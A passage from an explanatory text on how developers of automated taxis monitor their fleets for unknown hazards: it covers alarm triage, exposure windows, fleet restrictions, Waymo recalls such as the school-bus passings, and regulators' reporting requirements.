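At five minutes each, 300 alarms take 25 hours, which is full-time work for three engineers. The developer can afford that, but keeping the engineers attentive is harder. An engineer who has watched 1,699 painted waterfalls and oddly shaped lorries may well click past the tree trunk. The developer can measure this by adding recordings of known hazards to the queue and counting how many the engineers notice.

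Software can do the first pass, for example by continuing each drive in simulation without the reaction and keeping the alarm only if the taxi comes close to something solid. Suppose such a filter removes 95% of the harmless alarms and keeps 90% of those that matter. About 15 alarms a day remain, of which roughly one in 93 matters, and the engineers have time to look at each one properly. Because the filter also discards one in ten of the alarms that matter, the developer should have someone check a random sample of what it removes.

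Grouping similar alarms saves more work. If 40 taxis stop for the same new billboard, one engineer can deal with all 40 alarms together. But a group that is too broad can hide a hazard. If the software files the tree trunk under "unusual trailer" with 200 painted trailers, an engineer who checks three examples will probably close the whole group.

The developer should also investigate a rare hazard after a single alarm. The fleet meets a scenario type that occurs once per 10 million km about every 33 days, and the alarm catches it about every 56 days. A rule that required three similar alarms before an investigation would take about five and a half months to trigger for that type. In that time the fleet would have met it about five times, twice without a timely alarm.

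Engineers can also use the confirmed cases to check the claims made at release. According to Betschinske and colleagues, clause 13 includes monitoring whether the residual-risk estimate was accurate. With the numbers above, engineers would expect to confirm about 11 hazardous encounters in 60 days. If they confirm 20, the estimate was almost certainly too low, because chance would produce 20 or more less than 1% of the time. A count of 11 would not show that the estimate was right, because it fits both one encounter per million km with 60% caught and two per million km with 30% caught, which is much more dangerous.

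### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time from the discovery of a hazard until the fleet can no longer encounter it. If taxis encounter a type of hazard once per 10 million km, a fleet driving 300,000 km a day encounters it 0.03 times a day on average. If the developer needs 60 days to correct the software, the expected number of encounters is 60 × 0.03 = 1.8. If a restriction keeps the whole fleet away from the hazard after two days, the number falls to 0.06.

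| Response | Expected encounters | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Correction after 60 days, no restriction | 1.8 | 83% |
| Restriction after 14 days | 0.42 | 34% |
| Restriction after 2 days that prevents 90% of encounters | 0.23 | 21% |
| Restriction after 2 days that prevents all encounters | 0.06 | 6% |

A restriction that is 90% effective and takes two days to put in place is better than a perfect one that takes two weeks. A developer can act that quickly only if it has prepared restrictions beforehand, and Werling and colleagues likewise include precautionary measures in their account of field monitoring. Useful restrictions might be a lower top speed, a ban on driving on certain roads or in certain weather, and a longer gap behind other vehicles. The developer must test each one before release.

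The window opens only at discovery, after the fleet has already been exposed. If the alarm detects a fraction *d* of encounters in time, it misses an expected (1 − *d*)/*d* encounters before it first catches one, which is 0.67 at a 60% detection rate. This number doesn't depend on how rare the scenario type is, and a faster investigation doesn't reduce it.

The calculation also assumes that encounters are spread evenly over time, which is wrong when the hazard is an object that stays on the road. In December 2023 two Waymo cars struck the same pickup truck within minutes of each other.

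### Two cars and one towed pickup

On 11 December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the neighbouring lane. A Waymo car came up behind it in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo reported these details in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody.

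In ISO's terms, the triggering condition was a towed vehicle whose rear axle had a large steering angle, so it kept travelling to one side of the vehicle pulling it. Waymo's software could predict its future motion incorrectly. Neither the pickup nor the tow truck is unusual, so a novelty score computed on each detected vehicle might well have stayed low. The recall report does not mention a novelty alarm.

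Waymo escalated the events to its field safety process and developed an expedited software update. It installed the update on all 444 affected cars between 20 December and 12 January, nine to 32 days after the events. The report describes no restriction on the fleet in the meantime. Waymo (2024) called the pickup "improperly towed" and judged the chance of meeting such a combination exceptionally low.

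That judgement is probably right as an average over all driving, but in Phoenix that day, once one car had hit the pickup, the chance that another would meet it in the next ten minutes was far higher than usual. No engineer could have reproduced the scenario in time, but a simple automatic rule might have helped. After any contact, or any alarm with a hard stop, the developer's server could route other taxis away from the area until a person has looked at the recording. This rule would also cover the trailer with the tree trunk, which may stand on the same street all afternoon.

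### Restricting the fleet in practice

Two of Waymo's recalls in 2026 included restrictions. In one, according to NHTSA, the software could let a car enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until engineers could find and address the root causes. The company decided on a recall on 8 June, began software updates on 16 June, and started a gradual return to freeways on 25 June (NHTSA, 2026). The restriction was easy to define because a car can reliably tell whether it is on a freeway.

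Waymo also linked California's freeway ban of November 2026 to construction zones. It is not public whether the cause was the one that engineers had corrected in June. A careful developer would at least treat "closed construction zone on a freeway" as a known hazardous scenario again until it knew.

In the other recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that on higher-speed roads its cars might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that they might not be able to cross. The detection worked but the reaction was inadequate, and a novelty alarm could fail in the same way. Waymo had tightened the weather limits and updated the maps for all affected cars by 20 April, but NHTSA (2026) still listed the full remedy as under development. A weather limit is harder to enforce than a ban on freeways, since rain can start during a trip and water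 can collect where no map shows it.

### Hazards that raise no alarm

The process described so far begins with an alarm. In the example, the fleet encounters unknown hazardous scenarios nine times in a month, and the alarm misses between three and four of them. If the misses were random, the same types of scenario would eventually trigger an alarm, but some types, such as the misread road sign, probably never do.

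Other signals from the field cover part of this gap.

| Signal | What it can bring to light | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions and contacts | Any hazard that ends in an impact | Near misses, and the chance to act before harm |
| Hard braking and swerving | False braking for a road sign, late detections | Hazards to which the taxi never reacts |
| Disagreement between lidar and camera | The trunk, if the lidar detects it | Wrong decisions based on correct perception |
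| Requests for remote help | Situations in which the software is unsure | Confident mistakes |
| Traffic citations, complaints, outside cameras | Illegal or alarming behaviour that the software treats as normal | Places with no witness |
| Random samples of driving | Every type, in proportion to its frequency | In practice, nearly all rare types |

Random samples are the only entry without a bias towards particular hazards, but they reveal unknown hazards very slowly. A team that watched 1,000 km of randomly chosen driving a day would take almost three years to see one unknown hazardous encounter.

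Two signals together can give an idea of what both miss. Suppose that in a year engineers confirm 66 hazardous encounters from novelty alarms and 44 from disagreements between lidar and camera, with 26 on both lists. If the signals are independent, the alarm catches the same share of all encounters as it does of the 44, which is 26/44. The total is then about

66 × 44 / 26 ≈ 112.

The two lists contain 84 different encounters, so both missed about 28 others. This estimate assumes that the two signals miss encounters independently. If both tend to miss the same ordinary-looking hazards, the true total is higher, and this error can't be detected from the calculation.

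Ordinary field data can also show where the detector is weak. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the ODD into situations, such as rain at night, and keep a separate failure estimate for each. The data can come from shadow mode, in which a component runs without influencing the driving. With the simplest settings, the estimated failure rate after *k* failures in *n* observations is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), with an uncertainty of 2/(*n* + 2).

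Suppose a detector misses 10 of 1,000 pedestrians on clear days and two of eight on rainy nights. The estimated miss rates are 1.1% for clear days, with 0.2% uncertainty, and 30% for rainy nights, with 20% uncertainty. A single rate for all driving would be 1.3%, which would not show the possible weakness on rainy nights or the lack of data about it. When the situation is uncertain, the method splits the observation. If rain is 70% likely, 0.7 of the observation counts towards rain.

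Herd and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on an object detector trained on a public driving dataset. They report that it exposed local weaknesses and gaps in the data that the single rate hid. The method assumes a roughly constant failure rate within each situation, and someone has to list the situations. "Clear, daytime, low wind" includes both ordinary trailers and the one with the trunk, so the method can refine known conditions but doesn't replace looking at odd recordings.

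### School buses and a scenario that stayed hazardous

Waymo's school-bus recall is a useful case for examining whether a developer had corrected a known scenario. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began to slow or stop for such buses and then drive past them. A novelty alarm probably would not have fired, because the buses were familiar.

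According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cause was a software release of 20 August that changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. The cars had a feature to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, this feature could make a car that was waiting for a school bus move off, as if it were in the way. A scenario that the cars had apparently handled thus became hazardous without the company's knowledge, moving from Area 1 to Area 3.

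| Date | Event | Status of the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | First known event, which Waymo found through field monitoring | Unknown |
| October | Engineers investigate a rising number of events and identify the behaviour | Known and hazardous |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides on an urgent software update | Known and hazardous |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the update on all affected cars | Known, and acceptable in Waymo's view |
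| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall of 3,067 vehicles | The same |

The last car received the update 56 days after the first event, close to the 60 days in the earlier example. Waymo knew of 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 passings and asked Waymo to accept a narrow restriction and stop driving at the usual pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo declined to suspend service in school districts because it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district had already objected that five of the 19 passings came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo told it about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Waymo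 was still installing the software until 17 November, so some of those cars may have been running the old version.

That explanation cannot account for what happened in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a bus with its lights flashing and asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five vehicles driven by people passed the same bus. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigation agency, NTSB, describes the incident.

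The car moved because a person gave it a wrong answer. In the fault Waymo described in the recall, the car moved because it classified itself as being in the way. The November update may have fully corrected that fault and still left the hazardous behaviour in place with a different cause. ISO 21448 covers this case, since assistance by a remote user is within its scope when it can lead to hazards. A retest that only repeats the original trigger would have passed, so the developer also has to look for other causes that could make the car drive past a bus, and test those.

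In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents under review happened after the company said the update was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

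Before the update, the cars were getting about one citation every four days, so eight months without any suggests a real improvement. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because schools close for the summer and the event of 22 September 2025 led to no citation either. Better evidence would come from counting how often cars meet a loading bus and how often they wait until the stop arm folds back. Until somebody has those figures, it is safer to label the scenario "known and hazardous".

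### What developers have to report

NHTSA opened its original school-bus investigation in October 2025 based on media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, NHTSA, 2025). The cars had not hit anything, and the main US reporting requirement for automated vehicles applies to crashes.

That duty comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01. An amendment in June 2025 extended the deadline for the most serious crashes from one day to five. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, the company told the agency the same day and filed the required report on 28 January, according to NHTSA (2026). Separately, federal rules (Part 573) require a manufacturer that decides on a recall for a safety defect to send NHTSA a report describing the defect, the chronology and the remedy, which is why the Waymo cases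 are public in such detail.

Neither duty covers a taxi that stops nine metres short of a tree trunk. The developer must file a recall report if it concludes that its detector has a safety defect, but until then it does not have to report the alarm, the recording or the triage.

The UN and EU rules work through type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle type before sale. Werling and colleagues note that UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service. The text adopted in 2020 also requires them to report critical incidents to the approval authority. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, also provides for in-service reporting. Both regulations can be amended, so a developer has to work from the version in force when it applies for approval.

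The transport research company TRL has proposed a scheme for Britain that is better suited to alarms. Under TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Safety Monitoring Framework*, a manufacturer would immediately report any event that invalidates the safety case, and send other monitoring data periodically so that the regulator can follow trends. A single stop in front of a trunk would probably reach the regulator as one entry in a periodic report. The manufacturer would have to report it immediately if it contradicted a claim the developer made at release, such as that the detector finds every solid object in the taxi's path.
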